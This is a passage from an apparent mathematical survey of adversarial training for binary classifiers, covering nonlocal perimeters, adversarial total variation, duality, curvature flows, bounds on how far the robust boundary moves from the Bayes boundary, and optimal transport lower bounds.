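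Statisticians usually multiply a fixed penalty by an adjustable strength. Here the budget ε sets both the strength of the penalty and the width of the strips, so changing ε also changes the penalty itself. Bungert and colleagues expect this to make it harder to track how the optimal region changes as ε grows.

### From regions to functions

Regions are awkward to optimise over, because the average of two regions is not a region. The average of two functions with values between 0 and 1 is another such function. As in the existence proof, let u(x) be the probability of answering 1 at x. The adversarial total variation extends the nonlocal perimeter to these functions:

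$$\mathrm{TV}_\varepsilon(u)=\frac1\varepsilon\int\Big(\sup_{\|x'-x\|<\varepsilon}u(x')-u(x)\Big)\rho_0(x)\,dx+\frac1\varepsilon\int\Big(u(x)-\inf_{\|x'-x\|<\varepsilon}u(x')\Big)\rho_1(x)\,dx .$$

If u is 1 on A and 0 elsewhere, this is exactly the nonlocal perimeter of A. The learner's problem becomes

$$\min_{0\le u\le1}\ \int u\,\rho_0\,dx+\int(1-u)\,\rho_1\,dx+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{TV}_\varepsilon(u).$$

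The first two terms are linear in u, and the third is convex. When two functions are averaged, the highest value of the average within a ball is at most the average of their highest values, since the peaks may lie in different places. Similarly, the lowest value of the average is at least the average of their lowest values. The third term subtracts the lowest value from the highest, so its value for the averaged function is at most the average of its values for the two functions. The problem is therefore convex, and every local minimum is a global one.

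The existence proof used an averaging formula to show that cutting an optimal u at almost any threshold gives an optimal region. That formula follows from a similar one for the total variation:

$$\mathrm{TV}_\varepsilon(u)=\int_0^1\mathrm{Per}_\varepsilon\big(\{u\ge t\}\big)\,dt .$$

Mathematicians call this a coarea formula. Because of it, solving the convex problem also solves the original problem over regions.

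The nonlocal perimeter shares a further property with ordinary perimeter. For any two regions A and B,

$$\mathrm{Per}_\varepsilon(A\cup B)+\mathrm{Per}_\varepsilon(A\cap B)\le\mathrm{Per}_\varepsilon(A)+\mathrm{Per}_\varepsilon(B).$$

An input within reach of the intersection is within reach of both regions, and an input within reach of the union is within reach of at least one. Set functions with this property are called submodular, and a coarea formula turns them into convex functions. Bungert and colleagues use submodularity to prove that the union and the intersection of two optimal regions are also optimal, which leads to a largest and a smallest optimal region.

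### The comparison with image denoising

Mathematicians who work on images know this kind of problem well. In the Rudin–Osher–Fatemi model, f is a noisy image and one looks for a cleaner image u that minimises

$$\tfrac12\int|u-f|^2\,dx+\lambda\int|\nabla u|\,dx .$$

The second integral is the classical total variation, which adds up all the changes in brightness. A speck of noise contributes a lot of variation for its size, so the model removes it. Removing a large object would spoil the fit, so the model keeps its edges.

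A related model uses |u − f| instead of the square. If f is a black-and-white picture of a shape Ω, the problem is to find the shape A that minimises the area on which A and Ω differ plus λ times the perimeter of A. Adversarial training has the same form when the classes do not overlap, with the labels in place of the noisy picture. Ω is then a region that contains all the 1s and none of the 0s, and the standard risk is the mass of data on which A and Ω differ.

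Suppose the 1s fill a disc of radius r and the 0s surround it, both with a density of 1. In the imaging model, the objective is 2πrλ if the disc is kept and πr² if it is deleted, so discs with a radius below 2λ disappear. (Shrinking the disc never gives a lower value than both of these options.) In the adversarial problem, labelling exactly this disc 1 gives a standard risk of zero, but the two strips have a mass of 4πrε, so the adversarial risk is 4πrε. Shrinking the region to radius r − ε lowers this risk to 4π(r − ε)ε, because the outer strip then contains no 0s. With r = 10 and ε = 1, the adversarial risk is 126 for the original disc, 113 for the smaller one and 314 for no disc at all.

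When r is at least 2ε, the difference between deleting the disc and shrinking it is

$$\pi r^2-4\pi(r-\varepsilon)\varepsilon=\pi(r-2\varepsilon)^2 .$$

The smaller disc is therefore better whenever r is above 2ε. If r is below 2ε, each 1 can be paired with a different 0 less than 2ε away. As with the bell curves, every region gets at least one point in each pair wrong, so no region does better than answering 0 everywhere. For larger r, pairing the 1s within 2ε of the edge in the same way shows that no region does better than the smaller disc. Adversarial training can remove small islands of one class inside another, much as denoising removes specks, but it also shrinks large ones.

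### Why gradient training needs a unique worst attack

Engineers usually train a robust network by searching for a damaging input x′, treating it as fixed, and adjusting the weights to reduce the loss at x′. Danskin's theorem justifies treating x′ as fixed if it is the unique worst input. If several inputs give the same highest loss, the adversarial loss may not be differentiable with respect to the weights.

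For example, let θ be a weight and suppose two attacks produce losses of 1 + θ and 1 − θ. The adversarial loss is 1 + |θ|, which is lowest at θ = 0, where the attacks tie. The loss has no derivative there, but automatic differentiation software still returns a number. A training step from this point that uses either attack has a slope of 1 or −1, so it moves θ away from the optimum. Bungert and Schmitt (2026), in *Duality for the Adversarial Total Variation*, consider uniqueness too strong an assumption for most real situations.

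Kinks are less of a problem in convex optimization, because algorithms that follow subgradients with shrinking steps can still reach the minimum. A subgradient at a kink is the slope of a line that touches the graph there and never rises above it. A network's loss isn't convex in its weights, so this guarantee does not apply to it. But the problem over functions u is convex, and Bungert and Schmitt work out its subgradients.

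### Attacks as random walks

They start by rewriting the adversary's maximum. The highest value of a continuous function u on a closed ball equals the largest average of u under any probability distribution on that ball, since one can put all the probability on a highest point. Choosing such a distribution for every starting point x defines a random walk whose steps have length at most ε. The dual variables are two of these walks, m⁰ for inputs of class 0 and m¹ for inputs of class 1:

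$$\mathrm{TV}_\varepsilon(u)=\max_{m^0,\,m^1}\left\{\iint\frac{u(x')-u(x)}{\varepsilon}\,dm^0_x(x')\,\rho_0(x)\,dx-\iint\frac{u(x')-u(x)}{\varepsilon}\,dm^1_x(x')\,\rho_1(x)\,dx\right\}.$$

The fraction is called the nonlocal gradient of u. For fixed walks, the expression is linear in u, and one can regroup it by location, which is a form of integration by parts. The regrouping produces the nonlocal divergence of the walks. To compute it at each location, one takes the mass that leaves minus the mass that arrives, divided by ε, for class 0 and subtracts the same quantity for class 1.

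Adding the standard risk makes the terms for departing mass cancel. If ρ₀ᵐ and ρ₁ᵐ are the class distributions after one step of the walks, the whole problem becomes

$$\min_{0\le u\le1}\ \max_{m^0,\,m^1}\ \int u\,d\rho_0^m+\int(1-u)\,d\rho_1^m ,$$

which is the ordinary risk on the attacked data.

Bungert and Schmitt prove that, for a continuous function u on a compact space, the subgradients of the adversarial total variation are exactly the negative nonlocal divergences of walks that attain the maximum. If u attains its maximum at a single point and its minimum at a single point in every ball, the walks are deterministic and there is only one subgradient. If there are ties, the adversary can mix several attacks, and each mixture gives a subgradient.

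The bell curves show how one can use a subgradient to check a classifier. If u increases from left to right, the best attack moves every 0 to the right by ε and every 1 to the left by ε. The slope of the whole objective with respect to u(x) is then

$$\rho_0(x-\varepsilon)-\rho_1(x+\varepsilon).$$

For ε below 1, this is positive to the left of 0 and negative to the right. To lower the risk, u should be as small as possible on the left and as large as possible on the right. The cut at 0 has this form, and the problem is convex, so the cut is optimal.

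The min-max form also suggests an algorithm that alternates between two steps. The first would raise u wherever attacked 1s outnumber attacked 0s and lower it where they don't. The second would redirect the walks of the 0s towards higher values of u and those of the 1s towards lower values. Antonin Chambolle and Thomas Pock's 2011 primal-dual algorithm alternates in this way for image denoising. Bungert and Schmitt call a version for adversarial training a natural next step, but they do not construct one.

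Two obstacles remain. The first is that an optimal classifier usually jumps at its boundary, so the theorem for continuous functions does not cover it. For bounded functions that may jump, Bungert and Schmitt use walks whose steps have a density, and usually no such walk is optimal. If u has a single peak, for instance, the best attack sends nearby 0s exactly to the peak, and no density can describe that step. Subgradients are then only limits of nonlocal divergences. The second obstacle is the size of the grid. With 100 cells along each axis, a grid has a million cells in three dimensions, and a walk needs a number for every pair of cells within ε of each other. Images have far more dimensions, which makes solving the problem on a grid impractical for them.

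### Resisting most perturbations

Robust classifiers are often less accurate on unperturbed data. Probabilistically robust learning tries to reduce this drop in accuracy by requiring a classifier to resist most perturbations instead of all of them. It perturbs each input x at random, for instance by drawing a point uniformly from the ε-ball around x, and counts x as an error only if the classifier mislabels the perturbed point with probability above some tolerance p.

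Bungert, García Trillos and colleagues (2023), in *It begins with a boundary*, found that this definition is flawed because it ignores the label the classifier gives x itself. In the plane, a disc of radius 0.3ε covers 9% of a disc of radius ε. Suppose p is 10% and the training inputs are far apart. A classifier could give the wrong label within 0.3ε of every training input and the right label in the rest of each ball. It would then have zero loss even though it got every training input wrong.

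Bungert and colleagues propose a repair based on the perimeter identity. They keep the standard risk, which counts every misclassified input, and soften only the perimeter. A correctly classified input near the boundary counts toward the perimeter only if more than a share p of its perturbations receive the wrong label. For the bell curves with the cut at 0, an input at distance t from the cut has a share (ε − t)/(2ε) of its perturbations on the wrong side, so it counts if t is below (1 − 2p)ε. At ε = 0.5 and p = 10%, the strips narrow from 0.5 to 0.4, and the error falls from 30.9% to 27.4%. At p = 50%, the strips vanish, leaving only the standard risk.

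In high dimensions, the same tolerance reduces protection far more, because most of a ball's volume lies close to any given plane through its centre. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 entries. If the boundary is flat and the image is only 0.023ε from it, 90% of the perturbations in the Euclidean ε-ball leave the classification unchanged. An adversary who can choose the direction can still change it from any distance below ε.

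The abrupt threshold at p also makes it hard to prove that an optimal classifier exists. Bungert and colleagues prove this for classifiers that return probabilities, but not for regions. For regions, they replace the threshold with the function min(t/p, 1), where t is now the share of perturbations that receive the wrong label. This is the average loss over the worst share p of perturbations, known in finance as the conditional value at risk. If t is 4% and p is 10%, its value is 0.4. They prove that an optimal region exists for this function and for any other function of t that is concave and never decreases.

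Adding only random noise to the training data does not produce a penalty of this kind. The noise blurs each class density, and it can move a misclassified input to the correct side of the boundary as easily as it can move a correctly classified one to the wrong side. The risk with noise can therefore be lower than the standard risk.

### Where the identity stops

For any loss, the adversarial risk equals the standard risk plus a nonnegative penalty. With the 0-1 loss, this penalty is a perimeter, because only inputs near the decision boundary contribute. Most networks train with the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to the right label. If an attack lowers that probability from 0.99 to 0.90, the loss rises by 0.095 although the predicted label stays the same. With this loss, the penalty therefore acts wherever the classifier's confidence varies, and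 Bungert and colleagues note that optimizing over regions and optimizing over functions may no longer give the same solution. Regression with general functions is similar, since the penalty depends on the values of y as well as on how much the function varies.

With three or more classes, one can still separate inputs that are already misclassified from those that become misclassified only when the adversary perturbs them. But the exact link between regions and functions no longer holds. In the example with three inputs at the corners of a triangle, choosing labels at random does better than any fixed labeling.

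The identity holds for every measurable region, including one that a neural network produces. But convexity depends on being free to choose any function u. The average of two networks' outputs is generally not the output of another network of the same design, so training searches a set that isn't convex. Computing the nonlocal perimeter directly wouldn't take less computation than adversarial training, because it requires knowing which correctly classified inputs lie within ε of the boundary, and these are exactly the inputs for which a successful attack exists.

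## How the decision boundary moves as the budget changes

When the budget ε is zero, the best robust classifier is the Bayes classifier. As ε grows, the strips on either side of the boundary widen, and the best boundary usually moves. For small ε, one can calculate where the boundary moves and how fast the risk rises, because the nonlocal perimeter then behaves almost like an ordinary length.

### From strips to length

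For a disc in data of constant density, the nonlocal perimeter was the circumference times the combined density. For any region A with a smooth boundary and continuous class densities, it approaches a similar quantity as ε shrinks, the weighted perimeter

$$\mathrm{Per}(A)=\int_{\partial A}(\rho_0+\rho_1)\,dS ,$$

where dS measures length in the plane and area in three dimensions. A stretch of boundary adds more to this perimeter where inputs are common.

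Pointwise convergence keeps the region A fixed while ε shrinks. But the optimal region changes with ε, and pointwise convergence doesn't determine the limit of the perimeter when the region also changes. Suppose two equally common classes lie on a line, class 1 uniform between −1 and 0 and class 0 uniform between 0 and 1, so that each has density ½. The region from −1 to 0 labels everything correctly, and its nonlocal perimeter is ½ + ½ = 1 for every small ε. If the cut moves from 0 to ε, the inner strip, from 0 to ε, contains no class 1 points, so the nonlocal perimeter falls to ½. As ε shrinks, the shifted regions converge to the original one, but their nonlocal perimeters stay at ½ instead of approaching 1.

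Gamma-convergence takes such moving competitors into account. Functionals F_ε Gamma-converge to F if two conditions hold:

- Whenever regions A_ε converge to A, F(A) is at most the lower limit of F_ε(A_ε).
- Every region A is the limit of some regions A_ε for which F_ε(A_ε) converges to F(A). These form a recovery sequence.

Regions converge here if the volume on which they differ from the limit tends to zero. Suppose each A_ε minimises F_ε and these minimisers converge to A. For any other region B with recovery sequence B_ε,

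$$F(A)\le\liminf_{\varepsilon\to0}F_\varepsilon(A_\varepsilon)\le\lim_{\varepsilon\to0}F_\varepsilon(B_\varepsilon)=F(B),$$

so A minimises F. Pointwise convergence allows no such conclusion.

Bungert and Stinson (2024) proved in *Gamma-convergence of a nonlocal perimeter arising in adversarial machine learning* that the nonlocal perimeter Gamma-converges to a weighted perimeter on any bounded domain with a reasonably regular edge, if the total density stays above some positive constant. The class densities may jump. Where they are continuous, the weight is ρ₀ + ρ₁, as in the formula above. Where both jump, the weight is the smallest of three values, which correspond to leaving the boundary in place, shifting it slightly to one side, and shifting it slightly to the other. In the example these are 1, ½ and ½, so the limiting perimeter is ½.

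### Which Bayes classifier the adversary selects

The adversarial risk contains the perimeter multiplied by ε, so the penalty itself disappears as ε shrinks. Its influence becomes visible if one subtracts the Bayes error R₀* and divides by ε:

$$\frac{R_\varepsilon(A)-R_0^*}{\varepsilon}=\frac{R_0(A)-R_0^*}{\varepsilon}+\mathrm{Per}_\varepsilon(A).$$

This quantity has the same minimisers as the adversarial risk. As the budget shrinks to zero, the first term on the right grows without limit for any fixed region that is not a Bayes classifier. The term is zero for a Bayes classifier, so only the perimeter remains. Bungert and Stinson prove, under a condition discussed below, that any sequence of optimal robust classifiers has a subsequence converging to a Bayes classifier with the least weighted perimeter.

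When there are several Bayes classifiers, the choice among them matters. Suppose that the two labels are equally likely everywhere between −1 and 1, with a total density of 0.2 + 0.2x². Every cut there gives the same standard risk, but an adversary with a budget of 0.1 adds 2.0 percentage points of error if the cut is at 0 and 3.3 if it is at 0.8. Adversarial training therefore places the cut where the data are sparsest. A 2026 paper by Yannick Lunk and colleagues extends the selection result to parametric models, including two-layer neural networks.

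Bungert and Stinson's source condition comes from the theory of inverse problems. It requires some least-perimeter Bayes classifier to have a recovery sequence that differs from it by a volume shrinking faster than ε. This holds automatically when the densities are continuous and the boundary is smooth enough, because the classifier can serve as its own recovery sequence. The condition can fail if the densities jump.

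It fails in one of the paper's own illustrations. Class 0 has density 3/16 from −2 to −1, 2/16 from −1 to 1 and zero beyond 1. Class 1 has densities zero, 2/16 and 5/16 on the same three stretches. Every cut between −1 and 1 is a Bayes classifier with an error of 25%. The cut at −1 has the smallest limiting perimeter, 3/16 compared with 4/16 for the others. But a perimeter near 3/16 requires moving the cut left by about ε, which adds about 3ε/16 to the standard risk. The adversarial risk is 1/4 + 5ε/16 at −1 and 1/4 + 4ε/16 at every cut from −1 + ε to 1 − ε. The pairing argument used for the bell curves shows that no region has a lower risk than the second value, so adversarial training does not favor the cut at −1.

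One can also keep the penalty from vanishing by fixing its strength at some number α while the strips shrink. Bungert and Stinson show that the problem then Gamma-converges to minimising the standard risk plus α times the weighted perimeter. For finite ε the objective equals

$$\frac{\alpha}{\varepsilon}\,R_\varepsilon(A)+\Big(1-\frac{\alpha}{\varepsilon}\Big)R_0(A).$$

With α = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, this is five times the adversarial risk minus four times the standard risk. It is no longer adversarial training in the usual sense, because it subtracts a term for errors that occur without an attack.

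### How fast the lowest risk rises

García Trillos and Jacobs draw a second consequence from the variational analysis. If R_ε* is the lowest adversarial risk and Per* is the smallest weighted perimeter of any Bayes classifier, then for smooth densities

$$R_\varepsilon^*=R_0^*+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{Per}^*+o(\varepsilon),$$

where o(ε) stands for an error that shrinks faster than ε. They compare the formula to Danskin's theorem. When a parameter changes a minimisation problem slightly, one can calculate the first-order change in the minimum as if the minimiser had stayed where it was.

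For the two bell curves, the Bayes boundary is the single point 0, and its weighted perimeter is the total density there, ½φ(1) + ½φ(1) = 0.242. At ε = 0.1, the formula gives an error of 15.9% + 2.4% = 18.3%, close to the exact value, Q(0.9) = 18.4%. At ε = 0.5, it gives 28.0%, while the exact value is 30.9%, so the higher-order terms matter.

This formula also depends on smoothness. For the two uniform classes that meet at 0, the limiting perimeter is ½. But pairing each class-0 point within 2ε of the boundary with the class-1 point 2ε to its left shows that the lowest risk is exactly ε, so its slope in ε is 1, the pointwise value.

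García Trillos and Jacobs interpret Per* as the rate at which a robust classifier loses accuracy under attack. Accuracy on unperturbed data falls much more slowly for small budgets, because it depends only on how far the boundary moves.

### A differential equation for the threshold

García Trillos and Murray (2020), in *Adversarial Classification*, treat ε as a kind of time and follow the optimal boundary as it increases. On a line, suppose the classifier answers 1 to the right of a cut t. Under attack it misclassifies the 0s to the right of t − ε and the 1s to the left of t + ε. Moving t slightly to the right saves 0s at t − ε and loses 1s at t + ε. At the best cut these effects balance:

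$$\rho_0(t-\varepsilon)=\rho_1(t+\varepsilon).$$

At ε = 0 this is the usual rule that the Bayes boundary lies where the densities are equal. For positive ε, the densities at the cut itself no longer matter. Differentiating the condition with respect to ε gives an equation for the speed of the cut:

$$\frac{dt}{d\varepsilon}=-\frac{\rho_0'(t-\varepsilon)+\rho_1'(t+\varepsilon)}{\rho_1'(t+\varepsilon)-\rho_0'(t-\varepsilon)} .$$

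At ε = 0 the numerator is the slope of the total density, and the denominator is positive because class 1 becomes the more likely class as we cross the cut from left to right. The cut therefore initially moves towards lower data density. If a classifier has several cuts, each follows its own equation, and a standard numerical solver can track them all without optimisation.

In the symmetric bell-curve example the cut stays at 0. Now let class 1 make up 60% of the data and class 0 the other 40%, with the same means and variances. The balance condition becomes 0.4φ(t − ε + 1) = 0.6φ(t + ε − 1), and taking logarithms gives

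$$t=-\frac{\ln 1.5}{2(1-\varepsilon)} .$$

| Budget ε | Best cut | Error under attack | Error on unperturbed data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.203 | 15.4% | 15.4% |
| 0.25 | −0.270 | 21.9% | 15.4% |
| 0.5 | −0.405 | 29.5% | 15.8% |
| 0.75 | −0.811 | 37.2% | 19.1% |

As ε grows, the cut moves left and enlarges the region of the more common class. As ε approaches 1, the cut tends to minus infinity, and the classifier predicts 1 for every input, with an error of 40%. At ε = 0.5, moving the cut from its Bayes position lowers the error under attack from 29.8% to 29.5% and raises the ordinary error by less than half a percentage point. Most of the error the adversary adds here is therefore unavoidable, wherever the learner places the boundary.

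A classifier could satisfy the balance condition without being the best, because the condition is only first-order. In this example, the pairing argument rules that out for every ε below 1. García Trillos and Murray use the same kind of argument, in the form of optimal transport, to prove that on a line, under mild assumptions on the densities, the differential equation started from the Bayes classifier gives the globally best robust classifier up to some positive budget ε₀. The result must be limited to small budgets because cuts can meet or disappear as ε grows, as the small discs did in the comparison with image denoising.

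### Where curvature enters

In higher dimensions the boundary can bend. Let ν be the outward unit normal at a boundary point x, and let κ₁, κ₂, … be the principal curvatures there, with signs chosen so that they are positive on a ball. Push a small patch of the boundary outwards. The adversary can now reach additional 0s at a distance ε outside, where the corresponding patch is larger by the factor ∏(1 + εκᵢ). In exchange, 1s at depth ε inside become safe, where the patch is smaller by the factor ∏(1 − εκᵢ). At an optimal boundary the two effects balance:

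$$\rho_0(x+\varepsilon\nu)\prod_i(1+\varepsilon\kappa_i)=\rho_1(x-\varepsilon\nu)\prod_i(1-\varepsilon\kappa_i).$$

This holds for the Euclidean norm, as long as the boundary is smooth and ε is small compared with its radii of curvature. Write ρ for the total density ρ₀ + ρ₁, H for the sum of the curvatures (the mean curvature) and ∂_ν for the rate of change in the outward direction. Keeping only terms of first order in ε gives

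$$\rho_1(x)-\rho_0(x)\approx\varepsilon\,\big(\partial_\nu\rho+\rho H\big).$$

Without an adversary, the right side is zero. With one, a bulging boundary has to lie where 1s outnumber 0s. A point on the Bayes boundary therefore starts to move outwards at the speed

$$v=-\frac{\partial_\nu\rho+\rho H}{|\partial_\nu(\rho_1-\rho_0)|}$$

per unit of budget. The first term in the numerator is the drift towards thinner data. The second pulls bulges in and fills dents, which shortens the boundary. The denominator measures how sharply the labels change across it, and a sharp change holds it in place.

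Suppose the Bayes region is a disc of radius r in the plane, the total density near the edge is a constant c, and ρ₁ − ρ₀ falls at the rate c/2 per unit of distance across the edge. The curvature is 1/r, so v = −2/r. The radius shrinks by 0.2ε for a disc of radius 10 and by 0.5ε for a disc of radius 4.

García Trillos and Murray show that the same formula describes the boundary's initial movement when one minimises the standard risk plus ε times the weighted perimeter. For a very small budget, an adversary therefore has the same effect on the boundary as an explicit penalty on its length. They note that this agrees with experiments by Seyed-Mohsen Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, who found that robust training tends to produce less curved boundaries and then penalised curvature directly. The theory does not prove that observation. In higher dimensions, García Trillos and Murray's optimality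 theorem assumes that the evolution equation has regular solutions, which they do not prove.

### Iterated training as a curvature flow

Geometers have long studied mean curvature flow, in which every point of a surface moves inwards at a speed equal to the mean curvature. The velocity above resembles it, but adversarial training solves one problem for each ε and always refers back to the same labelled data. It does not carry on from its previous answer. Bungert, Laux and Stinson (2024), in *A mean curvature flow arising in adversarial training*, modify the training problem so that it does. Their scheme starts with a Bayes classifier A₀ and chooses each new region by

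$$A_{k+1}\in\arg\min_A\ \int_{A\triangle A_k}\frac{\mathrm{dist}(x,\partial A_k)}{\varepsilon}\,\rho(x)\,dx+\mathrm{Per}_\varepsilon(A),$$

where A △ A_k is the set on which the new and old classifiers disagree. The integral penalises disagreement, and more heavily far from the old boundary.

The distance factor makes the boundary move at the right speed. If the total density is constant and a patch moves inwards by s, then per unit of area the integral adds ρs²/(2ε) to the objective and the shorter boundary subtracts about ρHs. The objective is smallest at s = εH, which is mean curvature flow with a time step of ε. Without the distance factor, the integral would add ρs/ε. For small ε this exceeds ρHs for every s > 0, so a smooth boundary would never move.

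Bungert and colleagues prove that a version of the scheme with a unique solution at each step converges, as ε tends to zero, to a weighted mean curvature flow as long as the flow stays smooth. The inward speed is H + ∂_ν log ρ, which is the numerator in García Trillos and Murray's formula divided by ρ instead of by their denominator. The proof is delicate because ε is both the time step and the width of the strips of data used to compute the perimeter, so a single step moves the boundary a distance comparable to that width.

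They describe the scheme as preparation for an adversary with a total budget T who spends it in steps of ε and can respond to a new classifier up to T/ε times. They also suggest that adversarial training may work because it locally shortens the decision boundary. The flow supports that idea only indirectly, because later steps no longer compare the classifier directly with the labels. With a constant density, a disc of initial radius r shrinks to radius √(r² − 2t) at time t and disappears at t = r²/2, regardless of the labels inside it, so running the scheme for long would reduce accuracy. In the denoising comparison, ordinary adversarial training kept the cleanly separated disc whenever its radius was above 2ε.

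A single step after A₀ is closer to practical. It amounts to adversarial training on labels supplied by the Bayes classifier, with each input weighted by its distance to the other class. Computing these distances exactly takes a lot of computation in high dimensions, but Bungert and colleagues point to attacks that search for the smallest successful perturbation, whose size approximates the distance.

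A different construction separates the two roles of ε. One fixes the range r of the perimeter, lets the time step go to zero, and obtains a flow that still depends on r. Bungert and Schmitt note that the curvature in such a flow remains nonlocal. Anastasi, Cagnetti and Morini (2026), in *Anisotropic Minkowski Flows*, develop the theory for arbitrary norms, including those whose balls have flat faces, such as the maximum norm used for images. Their perimeter is the volume within r of the boundary, divided by 2r. In the Euclidean case its curvature at a boundary point is

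$$\mathcal K_r=\frac{\prod_i(1+r\kappa_i)-\prod_i(1-r\kappa_i)}{2r},$$

which differs from H by an amount of order r². The first product belongs to the outer strip and the second to the inner one. If the region is so thin that the inner strips from opposite sides overlap, the second product drops out.

Thin regions behave differently under the nonlocal flow. Ordinary curvature flow does not move a straight strip, because its sides are flat. Under the nonlocal flow, each side of a strip narrower than 2r has curvature 1/(2r), so both sides move inwards until the strip disappears. Anastasi and colleagues prove that weak solutions exist from any closed starting region, and that the flow converges to ordinary (possibly anisotropic) curvature motion as r shrinks, except where the limiting boundary fattens into a set with volume. Their perimeter weights every location equally, so these results do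 not yet cover the densities of a classification problem.

### What robustness costs in accuracy

If the robust boundary stays close to the Bayes boundary, robustness should cost little accuracy on ordinary data. Two well-known results seem to contradict this. As Morris and colleagues recount, Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues constructed a two-class problem in which no linear classifier has both a small standard risk and a small adversarial risk. Preetum Nakkiran gave a problem in which every linear classifier satisfies

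$$(\text{adversarial risk})+(\text{standard risk})^{\gamma}\ge1$$

for some positive γ. If γ were ½, a linear classifier with a standard error of 1% would have an adversarial error of at least 90%.

Three points in the plane show how this can happen. Let (−10, 0.1) and (10, 0.1) have label 1 and (0, −0.1) have label 0. A nearly horizontal line separates the two labels, but any line that does so passes within 0.4 of all three points, so an adversary with a budget of 0.5 can make the classifier get all three wrong. A classifier that answers 0 in the vertical band between x = −5 and x = 5, and 1 elsewhere, gets all three right and withstands the same attack. The conflict between accuracy and robustness comes from requiring a straight boundary. Nakkiran similarly concluded that robustness may be at odds with simplicity rather than accuracy.

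Morris and colleagues study the opposite extreme, in which the learner can choose any region. They measure how far an optimal robust region A_ε is from the Bayes region A₀ by the Hausdorff distance, the greatest distance from any point of one region to the other region. Within any bounded part of space they prove

$$d(A_\varepsilon,A_0)\le\begin{cases}C\sqrt\varepsilon&\text{if the Bayes boundary may have corners,}\\ C\varepsilon&\text{if it is of class }C^{1,1},\end{cases}$$

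for the Euclidean norm, with similar results for other norms. The Bayes boundary must be locally Lipschitz, which allows corners but not cusps. The total density must be positive, and the difference between the class densities must grow at least in proportion to the distance from the Bayes boundary.

The earlier bound by Morris and Murray was of order ε^{1/(d+2)} in d dimensions. Ignoring constants, at ε = 0.01 it is 0.32 in the plane, 0.68 in ten dimensions, and above 0.99 for a CIFAR-10 image. The new bounds at this ε are 0.1 and 0.01 in every dimension, although their constants do depend on dimension. In the smooth case, C grows in proportion to d when the other quantities stay fixed.

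The proof shows that a robust region reaching too far beyond the Bayes region could be improved by cutting out a ball:

1. Among the certifiable points of A_ε with label 1, take the one farthest outside A₀, at distance D. Choose a ball B of radius r near it, on the side where 0s outnumber 1s.
2. Remove from A_ε every point within ε of B. The adversary can no longer push the 0s in B into the region, so those that were within reach before are now safe.
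3. Some 1s become newly vulnerable, all of them within 2ε of B. Shrinking this larger ball onto B moves each of them by less than 2ε, to a place where the adversary could previously attack 0s. One can therefore compare the loss with the gain location by location.
4. The shrinking compresses volume by the factor (1 + 2ε/r)^d, which exceeds 1 by about 2dε/r. The removal lowers the risk if the surplus of 0s over 1s in the ball, which is at least proportional to D, exceeds a constant times ε/r.

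Near a corner, the ball may have to be as small as D/2 to avoid A₀. The surplus is then the larger term when D² exceeds a constant times ε, which would contradict the optimality of A_ε, so D is at most of order √ε. Near a smooth boundary, a ball of fixed radius can be placed so that it barely cuts into A_ε, and the same comparison limits D to order ε. Exchanging the labels gives the bound on the other side.

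Both orders are probably the best possible. Rounding a right-angled corner at scale r reduces the perimeter term by about 0.43εr. It also mislabels an area of order r² in which the densities differ by an amount of order r, which adds an error of order r³. The reduction and the added error balance when r is of order √ε. Morris and colleagues offer this as a heuristic calculation, not a proof. For smooth boundaries, the edge of the shrinking disc already moves by an amount proportional to ε.

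Morris and colleagues prove the same rates for a classifier that labels a finite sample of n points. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the √ε bound requires n to exceed ε^{−3d/2}, and the ε bound requires slightly more than ε^{−2d}. At ε = 0.1 in three dimensions, that is about 32,000 points for the first bound and a million for the second. In ten dimensions, it is 10¹⁵ and 10²⁰. Having a sample in every ε-ball would take only about ε^{−d} points, and Bungert and Stinson prove that the perimeter of a sampled region Gamma-converges with little more than that. Morris and colleagues attribute the extra factor to their proof technique. Even the smaller sample size is impractical for images unless the data occupy far fewer dimensions than there are pixels, a case the theorem does not cover. Morris and colleagues state that ChatGPT 5.6 first supplied the proof of one lemma, which they used to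 extend the finite-sample theorem to norms that are not smooth.

The title of their paper calls the Hausdorff distance "geometric accuracy". This distance is the largest displacement of the boundary anywhere in the chosen part of space, however many inputs lie there, so it is not an error rate. It can still be turned into a bound on the standard risk, because the two densities are nearly equal close to the Bayes boundary. Shifting a smooth boundary by a distance s mislabels a layer of width s in which the densities differ by at most a multiple of s, so it raises the standard risk by an amount of order s². When s is of order ε, the increase is of order ε². In the 60–40 example, a budget of 0.1 raises the standard risk by less than 0.01 percentage points.

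The distance also does not measure how well the classifier withstands attack. For the two equally common bell curves, the distance is zero at every budget below 1, even though the error under attack nearly doubles by ε = 0.5.

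## Optimal transport and the lowest possible error with two classes

Pairing inputs of opposite classes gave the lowest adversarial risk for the bell curves and the discs. In *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019) proved that the best pairing gives the exact lowest adversarial risk for any two equally common classes. Finding that pairing is a problem in optimal transport, the mathematics of moving mass from one arrangement to another as efficiently as possible.

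### Couplings, costs and prices

Suppose two warehouses on a road, at kilometres 0 and 3, each hold half of a stock of flour, and two bakeries, at kilometres 1 and 5, each need half of it. A shipping plan fixes how much flour goes from each warehouse to each bakery. Mathematicians call such a plan a coupling. In general, a coupling of two probability distributions p₀ and p₁ is a joint distribution π of pairs (x, x′) in which x has distribution p₀ and x′ has distribution p₁. If moving a unit of mass from x to x′ costs c(x, x′), the optimal transport cost is the lowest average cost over all couplings:

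$$C(p_0,p_1)=\inf_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,x')\sim\pi}\,c(x,x').$$

Let the cost be the distance. Moving 0 to 1 and 3 to 5 has cost (1 + 2)/2 = 1.5, while the crossed plan, which moves 0 to 5 and 3 to 1, has cost (5 + 2)/2 = 3.5.

No plan costs less than 1.5, which we can prove by supposing that a haulier buys the flour from its owner at a price f(x) at each warehouse and sells it back at a price g(x′) at each bakery. The owner loses nothing by accepting if the mark-up g(x′) − f(x) never exceeds the shipping cost c(x, x′). The haulier's average margin is then at most the cost of any plan. Prices of 0 and 3 at the warehouses and 1 and 5 at the bakeries meet this condition and give an average margin of 3 − 1.5 = 1.5, so the uncrossed plan is optimal.

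The functions f and g are known as potentials. Kantorovich duality, after the mathematician and economist Leonid Kantorovich, is the theorem that the best prices always match the cheapest plan:

$$C(p_0,p_1)=\sup_{g(x')-f(x)\le c(x,x')}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim p_1}g(x')-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_0}f(x)\Big\}.$$

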